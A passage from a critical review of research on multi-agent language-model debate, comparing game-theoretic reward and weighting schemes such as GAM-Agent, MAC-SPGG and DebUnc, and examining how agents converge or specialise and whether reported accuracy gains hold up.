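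The reward tests have a similar gap, because none of them uses the task score alone as the reward. The score with random rewards, 62.71%, suggests that the content of the reward matters a lot. But the paper lists the same score elsewhere for a single, smaller Llama model, so it may be a copying error.

Letting the executors read each other's answers improved performance by only 1.1% and increased token use by 42.4%. This agrees with Bertalanič and Fortuna's finding that agents often do as well or better when they revise alone. Adding executors beyond four didn't help much unless there were more coordinators too. A system with nine executors, three coordinators and a central model scored 18.1% higher than the basic system, but it also made many more calls.

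### Paying agents to contribute

*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses free-riding, where an agent leaves the work to others. Suppose three agents can each contribute up to one unit of effort, and lose 1 point per unit contributed. The group multiplies the total by 1.8 and shares the result equally. Each unit then returns only 0.6 points to the agent that contributed it, so every agent does best by contributing nothing. But if they all contributed fully, each would gain 0.8 points.

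In their system, MAC-SPGG, the agents answer in sequence. Each reads the previous answer, or all the earlier ones, and writes its own. The last answer is the group's. Agent $i$ receives

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}C - P\,\mathbb{1}(C<B) + \gamma\frac{c_i}{B}C.$$

Here $c_i$ is the quality of the agent's own answer, $\ell_i$ is the cost of writing it, and $C$ is the quality of the final answer. The agents share a benefit of $\rho C$, and each loses $P$ if $C$ falls below a threshold $B$. The last term is a bonus for good work in a group that succeeds.

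The proofs in the 2025 version of the paper use different formulas. Liang and colleagues add up all the contributions to get the shared benefit, and the bonus is $\gamma c_{i-1}c_i/B$, which rewards an agent for contributing after the previous agent has. Their numerical example has three agents, with $\rho = 1.8$, $\gamma = 1.5$, $B = 1$ and $P = 0.5$. With a cost of 1 per unit, we can solve the example by working backwards from the last agent.

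Before the bonus, agent 3 loses 0.4 on each unit it contributes. The bonus adds 1.5 times agent 2's contribution per unit, so agent 3 contributes fully if agent 2 contributes more than $0.4/1.5 = 0.267$. Agent 2 responds to agent 1 in the same way. Agent 1 can't earn a bonus because no agent precedes it, so it contributes just enough for agent 2 to contribute fully.

| Game | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
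|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or penalty, ρ = 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 proof's reward, ρ = 1.8 | 0.267 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 reward, ρ = 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No bonus or penalty, ρ = 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row matches the published solution. Agent 1 still mostly free-rides and earns 1.09 points, while agent 2 earns 0.76. The 2026 bonus fixes this, because every agent gains 1.5 points per unit once agent 3 contributes fully.

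The last row shows how strong the theorem's assumptions are. Liang and colleagues prove that the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the sequence, whatever happened earlier. One condition is that $\rho$ exceeds $n$ times the highest marginal cost. With a cost of 1 and three agents, $\rho$ must exceed 3. If the shared benefit depends on the sum of the contributions, as in the 2025 proofs, an agent gains more from each unit it contributes than the unit costs, so it has no reason to free-ride even without a bonus. If the benefit depends only on the last answer, the bonus still matters, because without it an early agent can benefit only by improving what the last agent writes.

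Uniqueness rules out the problem in the cube game, where agents could settle on either of two answers. But the theorem treats the quality of an answer as something an agent can choose. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem can't choose to contribute a correct solution, however large the reward. The bonus also rewards agents for the quality of their own answers, not for how much they help the next agent.

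### Training on news, testing on mathematics

MAC-SPGG's training doesn't teach the language models to solve problems either. Liang and colleagues trained a small network to choose six settings for each model, including temperature and maximum length, and left the model itself unchanged. They trained the network on summaries of news articles, with rewards from a model that rates summaries, then tested the system on exam questions, mathematics and code.

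The settings used, $\rho = 1.8$, $\gamma = 1.5$, $B = 0.85$ and $P = 1.5$, don't clearly satisfy the theorem's conditions. If the best possible summary scores 1, the condition on the penalty holds only if the worst scores above about 0.37.

The main experiments used SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone, with worked examples | 67% | 92% |
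| Majority vote | 71% | 84% |
| Debate | 66% | 86% |
| ECON | 64% | 89% |
| MAC-SPGG, each agent reads the previous answer | 75% | 95% |
| MAC-SPGG, each agent reads all earlier answers | 69% | 93% |

MAC-SPGG's lead over a vote on MMLU is less impressive because the test had only 100 questions. The vote was also easy to beat on GSM8K, since it gave equal weight to SmolLM2, which scored about 50% alone. Qwen alone may be the most relevant comparison, and MAC-SPGG beat it by one to three points on GSM8K. ECON did worse than Qwen alone on both tests, so its large gains in Xie and colleagues' experiments didn't carry over.

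The order of the agents mattered much more than how much they could read. When SmolLM2 went last, accuracy on GSM8K fell to between 61% and 72%. One would expect this if the system mainly gives its final model drafts to work from.

Liang and colleagues also tested the agents without the game mechanism. Three copies of Qwen scored 74% to 77% on GSM8K without it and 94% to 95% with it. This gain is weaker evidence for the game than its size suggests, because one copy of Qwen scored 89% without any worked examples. Something about the control was making three copies worse than one. Poor default settings could explain this, for example if a low limit on length cut solutions short, and the trained network may simply have corrected those settings. One could test this by training the same network with the summary rating as its only reward, or by choosing sensible settings by hand.

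### Rewarding agreement

Both ECON's reward and GAM-Agent's full utility pay agents partly for agreeing, whether or not they are right.

Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, found in preliminary experiments that rewarding consensus often made agents less correct. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is still a reason to be careful about rewarding agreement, and their main experiments offer an alternative.

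Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned to work on puzzles while GPT-4o made suggestions, some of them misleading. In one puzzle, four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The correct cards are U and 9. If GPT-4o suggests turning over 8, Llama should ignore it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

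To teach this, they trained the agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] - \lambda_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{CF}}).$$

The first penalty keeps the agent's behaviour $\pi$ close to that of a reference model. The second keeps it close to $\pi_{\text{CF}}$, the same agent's behaviour when its prompt includes a statement that the partner's suggestion won't help. An agent that accepts suggestions just because someone made them will behave very differently with and without that statement, so its penalty will be larger.

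On the card puzzles, agents trained this way had an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for agents trained by standard reinforcement learning without the second penalty. On a task that involved working out the weights of blocks, their combined score for correctness and shared conclusions was 14.1, compared with 7.4. They shared more correct conclusions even though they weren't rewarded for agreeing. The agents learned better when the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, was 0.2 than when it was 0.01 or 1. GPT-4o was the partner in every test, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with other partners.

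This comparison is more informative than the ones for ECON and MAC-SPGG because it changes only one part of the training objective. The training also changes the language model itself, so the model can learn to reason differently rather than only sample differently.

### Training the models on games

Several projects from 2026 also train the language models themselves. *GARL* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the utilities from a game between agents into a separate training reward for each role. The agents' task is to rank the issues in a legal dispute by importance. Training improved the rankings and made small open models competitive with a strong closed one. Because this result is about ranking, it doesn't show that the same rewards would help a group answer questions with one right answer.

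Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take a simpler approach. They point out that individual rewards need complicated designs to encourage collaboration, and instead treat the agents as a team with a common problem. Their fine-tuned teams wrote text and code efficiently and to a high standard. If every agent receives the same reward for the group's result, no agent gains by letting the group fail, so the designer doesn't need a bonus to align their interests. It can still be hard to tell which agent deserves credit for the result, and an individual utility would be worth adding if it assigned that credit better than a shared reward does.

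Other researchers train models on games. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MARSHAL*, use self-play, where a model plays against copies of itself, to prepare models for working with other agents. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) trains models to reason in a structured way about games with several players. *GIFT* (2026) includes simple payoff tables such as the prisoner's dilemma and rewards choices that fit an equilibrium. It randomly transforms the payoffs during training so that a model can't memorise the numbers. Models trained in this way might follow a stated utility more reliably than the ones in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiments, where role descriptions often mattered more than payoffs, but they would still need a utility that rewards correct answers.

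## Can a game explain why agents come to differ?

A game can explain why agents come to differ if each agent chooses its own approach and earns more by solving what the others miss. GAM-Agent's experts instead differ because its designers gave them different prompts, and its full utility function rewards them for being alike. Researchers have also made agents differ without utilities, for example by selecting varied answers or training copies of a model on separate data. These methods make it more likely that at least one agent has the right answer, but the group's accuracy usually rises much less because the agents still have to recognise that answer.

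### Answers, skills and influence

Agents can differ in their answers, their skills or their influence. The three agents in the cube problem were copies of one model, so they had the same skills, but random sampling gave them different answers. Agents have different skills if they tend to solve different problems, but may still give the same answer to an easy question. Their influence differs if a formula gives them unequal weights, which it can do even if they all agree.

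### Where GAM-Agent's differences come from

Zhang and colleagues contrast GAM-Agent with DMAD (Diverse Multi-Agent Debate), a 2025 system that gives each agent a different reasoning method so that they don't all approach a problem in the same habitual way. They object that DMAD's designers impose this diversity from outside, without giving agents an incentive to differ, such as a "diversity contribution utility". They argue that diversity in GAM-Agent can "emerge naturally from the game", because agents gain weight in the areas where they are least uncertain.

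But GAM-Agent has no diversity contribution utility either. Its agreement term rewards similarity. If three agents have equal weights and their responses have a similarity of 0.1 to each other, an agent that copies another's response raises its agreement term from 0.07λ to 0.37λ. Copying therefore increases the agent's utility unless it makes the agent much less sure. GAM-Agent's actual weights leave this term out, which removes the reward for copying but doesn't add one for being different.

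A better argument for the claim depends on competition for influence. Suppose half the questions need text reading and half need object recognition, and two agents each choose one specialty. An agent's uncertainty is 0.1 on questions in its specialty and 0.7 on the rest. If both choose text, they have equal weights on every question, and the confidence part of the utility averages 0.30 for each. If one switches to objects, it gets 71% of the weight on object questions and 29% on text questions, and its average rises to 0.36. An agent can gain the most influence where the other is unsure, so this part of the utility encourages them to choose different specialties.

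The agreement term discourages agents from differing. If sharing a specialty raises the similarity of their responses by 0.4, and we ignore the penalty for group uncertainty, they do better by staying alike once λ exceeds about 0.32.

GAM-Agent's prompts assign each expert a specialty, so the experts never choose one. DMAD likewise assigns its agents their reasoning methods.

During a debate, the experts write new arguments and their influence changes, but their roles don't. The text expert kept the same model and job when its weight on logic questions rose from 0.35 to 0.46. If the other two experts shared the remaining weight equally, its uncertainty went from about 0.05 below theirs to about 0.36 below. It became more confident relative to the others, but that isn't evidence that it had learned to do anything new.

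A direct test would give three copies of a model the same prompt and see whether they came to take on different roles. None of the five ablations in the main GAM-Agent experiments does this. The benchmark scores also don't show whether a game can explain why agents come to differ. DMAD scored about 0.5 points higher on average than tit-for-tat debate, and GAM-Agent scored higher than both. But GAM-Agent also has critics and a module that links claims to parts of the image, so its lead could have several causes.

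### A game that produces specialists

Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems, method B solves 50%, and 40% are solvable by both. Two agents each choose a method. If the designer rewards each agent for its own accuracy, each chooses A whatever the other does. Together they solve only 60% of the problems, because the second agent solves the same ones as the first.

Now suppose the designer pays each agent for what it adds to the group's coverage, the share of problems that at least one agent solves. If $C$ is the coverage and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the agents' choices, agent 1 receives

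$$u_1 = C(s_1, s_2) - C(s_2).$$

The table gives both agents' payoffs in percentage points, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 uses A | Agent 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses A | 0, 0 | 20, 10 |
| Agent 1 uses B | 10, 20 | 0, 0 |

If both use A, either can gain 10 points by switching to B. The equilibria without random choices are the two in which one agent uses A and the other uses B, and these cover 70% of the problems. The agents started out identical, so this game explains why they come to differ.

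But the game doesn't explain which agent takes which method. Two copies with the same prompt have no way to decide, and if they choose independently they may settle on a third equilibrium, where each picks A two thirds of the time. They then often pick the same method, and average coverage is only 63.3%. Letting them choose in turn solves this, since the second agent can see the first agent's choice.

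The game also doesn't need a separate utility for each agent. The term $C(s_2)$ doesn't depend on what agent 1 does, so using the group's coverage $C(s_1,s_2)$ as both agents' utility would leave their incentives unchanged.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage of 70% doesn't mean that the group gets 70% of its answers right. On 40% of the problems both agents are right, and on 30% only one is. If the group picks the right agent in a fraction $r$ of those cases, its accuracy is

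$$40\% + 30\% \times r.$$

Choosing at random gives 55%, which is worse than using method A alone. The group beats A only if it picks the right agent more than two thirds of the time.

Rewarding coverage can encourage useless answers. On a question with four options, four agents can guarantee full coverage by each naming a different one, but their answers then contain no information about which is right.

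Some tasks avoid this problem because the group doesn't have to agree on one answer. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones responding to disasters whose severity changed unpredictably. After discussing the situation, the agents either voted on a single action for everyone or each made their own choice. When conditions changed quickly, the independent agents often had a coverage rate above 0.95, while the rate for the voting agents fell below 0.65.

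Coverage is the goal here, because the drones can attend several disasters at once. But the voting condition was a weak alternative, since it tended to send every drone to the same place. Voting on a plan that gave the drones different destinations might have done as well.

Wu and Ito hypothesise that groups perform best with moderate disagreement, because too little stops them exploring and too much leaves them uncoordinated. This hypothesis is about how agents' choices affect results. Prompts give their agents different roles, and the agents have no utility that rewards disagreement.

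### Starting with more varied answers

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better coverage improves debate. The researchers sampled ten responses to each question and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different final answers as possible. The accuracy figures below are averages over six benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
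|---|---|---|
| Right answer among five ordinary samples | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| Right answer among five selected samples | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy of ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of debate with selected samples | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |

Selection raised coverage by 12 and 16 points but improved debate by only 4.6 and 2.8 points. It brought debate to within about a point of a vote that used far fewer model calls. On MMLU, the largest of the six benchmarks, debate with selected samples scored more than two points lower than the vote with both models.

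Zhu and colleagues prove that starting with more varied answers can't make a debate less likely to succeed. But the proof assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct starting answers rises, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. Suppose ten samples for the cube problem contain 31 six times, 18 twice, and 13 and 1001 once each. Five random samples would include 31 three times on average. The most varied five include all four answers, so 31 appears at most twice. Agents that can check a solution will still find the right one, but agents that follow the majority lose useful information about how common each answer was.

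In ordinary debates, more varied starting answers went with slightly larger gains. The correlations were 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama over 26,624 questions. Both are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but even Qwen's accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in gains.

The researchers also trained the models to report their confidence accurately and to use each other's confidence when revising. The trained models averaged 75.5% and 70.9% without selection, and 76.0% and 70.8% with it. Once the agents had learned to judge answers better, more varied starting answers made almost no difference.

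### How agents become alike

Debate can also reduce diversity by drawing agents towards whatever most of them already think. In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explained this with a model that has no utilities. An agent reads the question $x$ and the responses $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and infers which underlying concept $\theta$ they express:

$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

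Every response counts as further evidence, even if it only repeats another. Suppose an agent working alone favours the right approach to the cube problem by 4 to 1, and each response that uses a certain wrong approach doubles the odds in favour of that approach. After reading one such response, the agent favours the right approach by 2 to 1. After three, it favours the wrong approach by 2 to 1, even if the second and third contained no new argument.

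Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the most likely concept approaches zero. They call this an echo chamber. If the agents share a misconception, expected accuracy falls as more of them hold it. In an experiment with 11 responses, the more responses contained an answer, the more likely models were to give it. Keeping only the five most varied responses weakened this effect.

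Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, use an even simpler model. Two agents each choose an answer with probability $p_t$ in round $t$. If they disagree, the answer wins with its original probability $p_0$:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t^2 + 2p_t(1-p_t)\,p_0.$$

An answer that starts at 60% rises to 64.8% after one round and 73.6% after three, while one that starts at 40% falls to 26.4% after three. The first round has exactly the same effect as a majority vote among three independent agents. The average belief can move, unlike in Choi and colleagues' martingale, but a better argument still has no advantage.

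They tested their model on Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects and may take at most twice as many as their opponent just took. Whenever a language model initially chose one move more than half the time, debate made that move more common, whether or not it was the best one. The formula's average error was −2.5%, but positive and negative errors could cancel out.

To counter this, Oh and colleagues had a model work out the game's strategy first, then had each agent write its own prompt. The win rate was 19% higher than with ordinary debate. But working out the strategy helped even without a debate, raising GPT-4o-mini's share of best moves from 40% to 57%. Varied prompts may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

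Another approach is to change what the agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter model to pick the responses that disagree most with each other and with the majority. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the two that chose A read only the argument for B. This method averaged 66.3% across four small models and six benchmarks, compared with 62.1% for ordinary debate and 63.3% for a majority vote.

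The system also shows agents confidence scores and the previous majority answer. Debates with only the scores averaged 62.2%, and those with only the majority answer averaged 62.8%, so the filter probably accounts for most of the gain. This is good evidence that agents benefit from reading less repetition. But the filter adds a model call to every round, so comparing the system with a vote that uses the same amount of compute would be a harder test.

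In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) preserved diversity by limiting contact between agents. Having every agent draft an answer alone before the discussion, as most debate systems already do, improved results by up to 3.3%. Restricting communication during the discussion improved them by up to 7.4%. On one reasoning benchmark, adding agents slightly raised accuracy, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered it.

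### Specialists through training

Training can make copies of a model diverge without rewarding them for being different. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) started with identical copies of a model. Some copies wrote first answers, and others acted as critics and revised them. After each set of debates, the researchers trained each answering copy on its own first answers that matched the final majority, and each critic on its own successful debates, including ones where it had corrected an early mistake. Each copy therefore learned from different examples, so small random differences between the copies could grow.

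Between the first and fifth rounds of training, Phi-3's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 66.0%, and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the researchers trained a single model in a similar way, its performance peaked after one round and then fell. The separately trained critics also assigned lower and lower probabilities to each other's responses, which suggests that they had developed different ways of reasoning. However, these probabilities measure differences in text, so the critics may still have been able to solve the same problems.

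The results after one round of training help to separate the causes. All three systems in the table use debate.

| Accuracy on MATH | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model, copied | 56.8% | 56.8% | 19.2% | 52.4% |
| Separately trained answering models | 50.8% | 56.6% | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Separately trained answering models and critics | 60.6% | 58.8% | 22.5% | 57.4% |

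Training the answering models separately helped only when the system also had critics trained to recognise and repair wrong answers. The improvement could come from differences among the critics or simply from training them to criticise. One could test this by training a single critic on all the critics' data and using copies of it.

### Personas, temperatures and mixed teams

The most systematic test of diversity comes from Ferreira and colleagues, whose study of 23 small open models also compared debate with voting. They wrote personas such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how similar each model's internal representations of them were. A team's diversity score is the determinant of its table of similarities. For three personas that all have similarity $s$ to each other, it is

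$$D = 1 - 3s^2 + 2s^3,$$

which is 0.5 when $s = 0.5$ and only 0.03 when $s = 0.9$. For each model, the researchers ranked every possible team of three from a list of 50 personas and tested 11 teams, ranging from the most similar to the most different.

| Task | Debate without personas | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 76.5% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
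| Common sense | 78.3% | 71.0% | 73.9% |

Personas lowered accuracy on all three tasks, but different personas lowered it less than similar ones. If the experiment had compared only the two persona teams, diversity would have looked helpful.

More varied personas didn't make the agents disagree more often in the first round, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether varied answers help. It also used deliberately strange personas and small models. On two tasks, the largest model, Llama-4-Scout, did better with varied personas than with a vote, scoring 87% against 83% on MMLU and 91% against 89% on common sense. Personas may interfere less with more capable models, though one model isn't enough to establish this.

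Giving samples different temperatures made no clear difference either. Compared with using a single temperature, it changed the accuracy of a vote by less than half a point on average, which is within the range of chance.

Mixing different models gives the agents different skills but usually adds weaker members. Estornell and Liu ran debates between three copies of one model and three of another. In all 12 comparisons, the mixed team scored lower than six copies of the better model. Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of three strong models averaged 93.7% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. After accounting for the members' ability, they found no benefit from adding more model families.

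Mixed teams corrected themselves more often, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Some teams of weaker models also did far better than their best member. In 19 cases on the knowledge tasks, debate beat that member by at least ten points, and by 13.5 on average. In those cases, a vote over the same models' answers, with a matched budget, gained 16.4 points.

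## Have game-based systems been shown to beat simpler debate?

GAM-Agent, ECON and MAC-SPGG all beat ordinary debate in their own published tests, and ALIGN beat a simple ranking of its agents' answers. But none of these tests shows that the game caused the improvement. GAM-Agent's closest rival, DebUnc, uses uncertainty scores without utilities, and GAM-Agent beats it by less than GAM-Agent's own scores vary between parts of the same paper. An experiment that changed only the weighting rule could show whether the game's weighting improves results, but it would need about 3,900 questions to detect a difference of one percentage point.

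### GAM-Agent's lead

Zhang and colleagues compared GAM-Agent with five other multi-agent systems, each with three agents and at most three rounds of debate. They used five vision-language models and four benchmarks: MMBench (general questions about images), MMMU (university-level questions with images), MVBench (questions about videos) and V\*Bench (small details in large images). GAM-Agent ranked first in every comparison. The table gives accuracy on MMBench for four of the models.

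| Model | One model alone | Tit-for-tat debate | DebUnc | GAM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 82.61% | 85.11% | 87.65% | 89.02% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 88.39% | 89.47% | 91.12% | 91.82% |
| InternVL3-14B | 83.54% | 86.01% | 88.86% | 90.15% |
| GPT-4o | 83.13% | 84.31% | 86.15% | 87.04% |

DebUnc came second with all four. On MMBench, MMMU and MVBench, GAM-Agent led it by 0.7 to 1.4 points with these models.

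The main tables don't include a majority vote, even though the paper's introduction criticises voting as too simple for complex visual reasoning. They also don't give the single model extra attempts. A question that goes through one round of GAM-Agent's debate takes at least 11 model calls: three experts and an integrator at the start, then three experts, three critics and the integrator again. A vote with the same number of calls would therefore use about 11 answers, perhaps more, because GAM-Agent also uses the model to extract claims and link them to parts of the image.

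V\*Bench is too small to separate GAM-Agent from DebUnc. When Qwen2.5VL-7B worked alone, its scores corresponded to 66 right answers out of 115 on attributes and 51 out of 76 on spatial relations, a total of 191 questions. GAM-Agent's overall lead over DebUnc was 0.43 to 0.64 points, depending on the model, or about one question.

The V\*Bench scores are also odd. With Qwen2.5VL-7B, GAM-Agent scored 62.38% on attributes, which is 71.7 questions out of 115. Averaging several runs could produce a fraction, but greedy decoding should give nearly the same answers each time. The six systems also finish in the same order with all five models and on both kinds of question, although neighbours in the ranking are usually less than one question apart and chance would normally swap some of them. Publishing the answers to individual questions would help explain this.

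### Uncertainty without a game

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) is designed to make agents in an ordinary debate rely less on answers that sound confident but are wrong. Three copies of a model answer over three rounds and then vote with equal weight. After each round, the program calculates how uncertain each agent was. One of the uncertainty scores tested is the average entropy of the agent's tokens, which GAM-Agent also uses in its score.

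The program can pass this information on by writing a confidence from 1 to 10 beside each response in the next prompt. It can also change the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If $A_j$ is the attention that agent $j$'s response would normally get and $U_j$ is that agent's uncertainty, the new attention is

$$A'_j = \frac{A_j/U_j}{\sum_k A_k/U_k}\,\sum_k A_k.$$

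DebUnc keeps the total attention on the agents' responses the same but gives more of it to agents with lower uncertainty. Suppose three agents have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each response would normally get 10% of the model's attention. DebUnc changes these shares to 18.2%, 7.3% and 4.5%. The least uncertain agent then gets 61% of the attention that goes to responses, while GAM-Agent's softmax would give it 49% of the influence.

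This method uses no utility function. Its weights directly change the calculation that produces the next token, so their influence is more definite than that of GAM-Agent's weights, which have an effect only if an integrator takes them into account.

Yoffe and colleagues tested DebUnc on exam questions, school mathematics, arithmetic and common misconceptions. They used 100 questions from each benchmark and repeated every test five times. The table gives average accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

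| What the agents receive | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses only (ordinary debate) | 53% ± 1 | 63% ± 1 |
| Entropy-based confidence in the prompt | 54% ± 1 | 63% ± 2 |
| Entropy-based attention | 55% ± 2 | 64% ± 1 |
| Perfect confidence in the prompt | 57% ± 1 | 67% ± 1 |
| Perfect attention | 67% ± 1 | 72% ± 1 |

With real uncertainty scores, DebUnc gained at most two points over ordinary debate, and the intervals overlap. The "perfect" versions use the correct answers to decide which agents to trust, so they can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown, but they show how much the results depend on the quality of the scores. Entropy was lower for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Better uncertainty scores could therefore improve debate much more than a better formula for turning poor scores into weights.

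DebUnc's second place with GPT-4o is hard to interpret because the GAM-Agent paper gives only GAM-Agent's settings for this comparison, so it is unclear which version of DebUnc was run. The version that changes a model's attention requires access to the model's code, and Zhang and colleagues could reach GPT-4o only through an interface that didn't even supply token probabilities. They must have used another version, probably one that put confidence in the prompt. In Yoffe and colleagues' tests, that version added at most one point to ordinary debate when it used real scores, whereas DebUnc beat tit-for-tat debate by 1.8 points with GPT-4o on MMBench.

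### Several scores for one system

The paper gives several different MMBench scores for GAM-Agent with the same model, which makes a lead of about one point less convincing.

| Model | Main comparison | Elsewhere in the paper | DebUnc |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 90.15% | 88.80% (ablations), 91.4% (cost study) | 88.86% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 89.02% | 86.53% (study of rounds), 89.0% (cost study) | 87.65% |
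| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 91.82% | 90.56% (uncertainty study), 90.86% (settings), 90.4% and 92.0% (cost study) | 91.12% |
| GPT-4o | 87.04% | 86.53% (settings) | 86.15% |

With each of the first three models, GAM-Agent's lowest score is below DebUnc's. With InternVL3-14B, GAM-Agent's highest and lowest scores differ by 2.6 points, twice its lead over DebUnc in the main comparison.

Different settings don't obviously explain this. The ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) and the study of rounds both name the same version of MMBench as the main comparison does, and use three experts and a limit of three rounds. The settings section names a different version for some of its scores, which could account for part of the variation. The researchers may also have improved the system between experiments. If so, they would need to rerun the smaller experiments on the final system to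 learn which parts produced its higher score.

The largest discrepancy is on MVBench, where GAM-Agent's score with GPT-4o is 79.52% in the main table but 70.58% in the settings section, almost five points below GPT-4o alone. This may be a copying error. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues also put GAM-Agent's gain with GPT-4o at "up to 2–3%", but the gains in the main tables range from 2.9 to 4.0 points.

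### What produces the gain?

The paper's most useful control is in an appendix on costs. Zhang and colleagues prompted the original model to refine its answer over three rounds, using its previous answers or simple feedback from other copies. This control had no uncertainty scores, weights or links between claims and evidence.

| Model | One answer | Simple refinement, three rounds | GAM-Agent, three rounds |
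|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 82.61% | 86.50% | 89.02% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 88.39% | 90.20% | 91.82% |
| InternVL3-14B | 83.54% | 88.50% | 90.15% |
| InternVL3-78B | 87.65% | 90.20% | 91.90% |

Simple refinement produced 53% to 75% of GAM-Agent's improvement on MMBench. With InternVL3-14B, it also beat four of the five rival systems in the main comparison, all except DebUnc. It trailed the lower of GAM-Agent's reported scores for the two smaller models (86.53% and 88.80%) by only 0.03 and 0.3 points. GAM-Agent's advantage over simple refinement may therefore be one or two points, or almost zero, depending on which of its scores are right.

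Tests with different numbers of debate rounds suggest that the initial weighting adds little. Without debate, GAM-Agent with Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 0.36 points more than the model alone, and most of its improvement came with the first round. That round updates the weights, but it also gives the experts another attempt, adds three critics and gives all the agents the list of disputed claims.

The ablations help to separate these ingredients. They use InternVL3-14B on MMBench.

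| Version of GAM-Agent | Accuracy | Average rounds | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.45% | 0 | 1,000 |
| One agent, no debate | 83.66% | 0 | 1,000 |
| No links between claims and evidence | 84.08% | 2.57 | 2,950 |
| No repeated debate | 84.52% | 1 | 1,500 |
| No uncertainty scores, equal weights | 85.47% | 2.91 | 3,420 |
| Fixed weights | 86.03% | 2.68 | 3,080 |
| Full system | 88.80% | 1.76 | 2,150 |

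Removing the links between claims and image evidence hurt the three-expert system more than any other single change. Without them, GAM-Agent still had its uncertainty scores, debates and changing weights, but it beat the base model by only 0.63 points and did slightly worse than the version without repeated debate. These links are a sensible way to make agents check their claims against the image, and they would work just as well in a system with no utility functions.

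The evidence that changing the weights improves GAM-Agent's accuracy is mixed. A version with fixed weights, the paper's closest test of the weights themselves, scored 2.77 points less than the full system. But the test of different values of the sharpness $\beta$ suggests that changing the weights adds little. At $\beta = 0.5$ the weights are nearly equal (agents with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would have weights of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28), yet GAM-Agent's accuracy was only 0.65 points below its best.

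If nearly equal weights lowered accuracy by only 0.65 points, it is surprising that fixed weights lowered it by 2.77. The fixed weights may not have been equal, in which case they could have favoured the wrong expert. Fixing the weights also changes when the debate stops, because they help to determine the group's average uncertainty. The fixed-weight version ran nearly one extra round on average, but this shouldn't have lowered its accuracy, since raising the limit beyond three rounds never made a noticeable difference.

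The version without uncertainty scores has a similar problem. It used equal weights, but it also replaced the rules for starting and stopping debates with simple heuristics, so either change could explain its lower score.

Comparing how much performance fell when each part was removed also doesn't show how much each part contributed to the gain. The drops from removing the evidence links, the repeated debate, the uncertainty scores and the changing weights add up to 15.1 points, but the full system gained only 5.35 points over the base model. The parts evidently depend on each other, so removing one also makes some of the others less useful.

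GAM-Agent's weights could still be worthwhile if they save computation. The full system used 30% fewer tokens than the version with fixed weights, but a simple rule that ends the debate after one round might save as much. The token counts are also puzzling. Without repeated debate, three experts and an integrator used only 1,500 tokens, while a single agent used 1,000. The experts may have written very short answers, or the program may have counted their shared image only once. The full system's count also differs between studies, at 2,500 tokens in the sensitivity study and 2,150 in the ablation study.

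The cost study doesn't resolve this, because it compares the price of renting a processor with the retail price of commercial models. It puts one version of GAM-Agent with Qwen2.5VL-72B at \$0.00011 per question, compared with \$0.00015 for a single call to the same model through a commercial API. If both were priced the same way, GAM-Agent would cost more because it makes several calls.

### What the other systems were compared with

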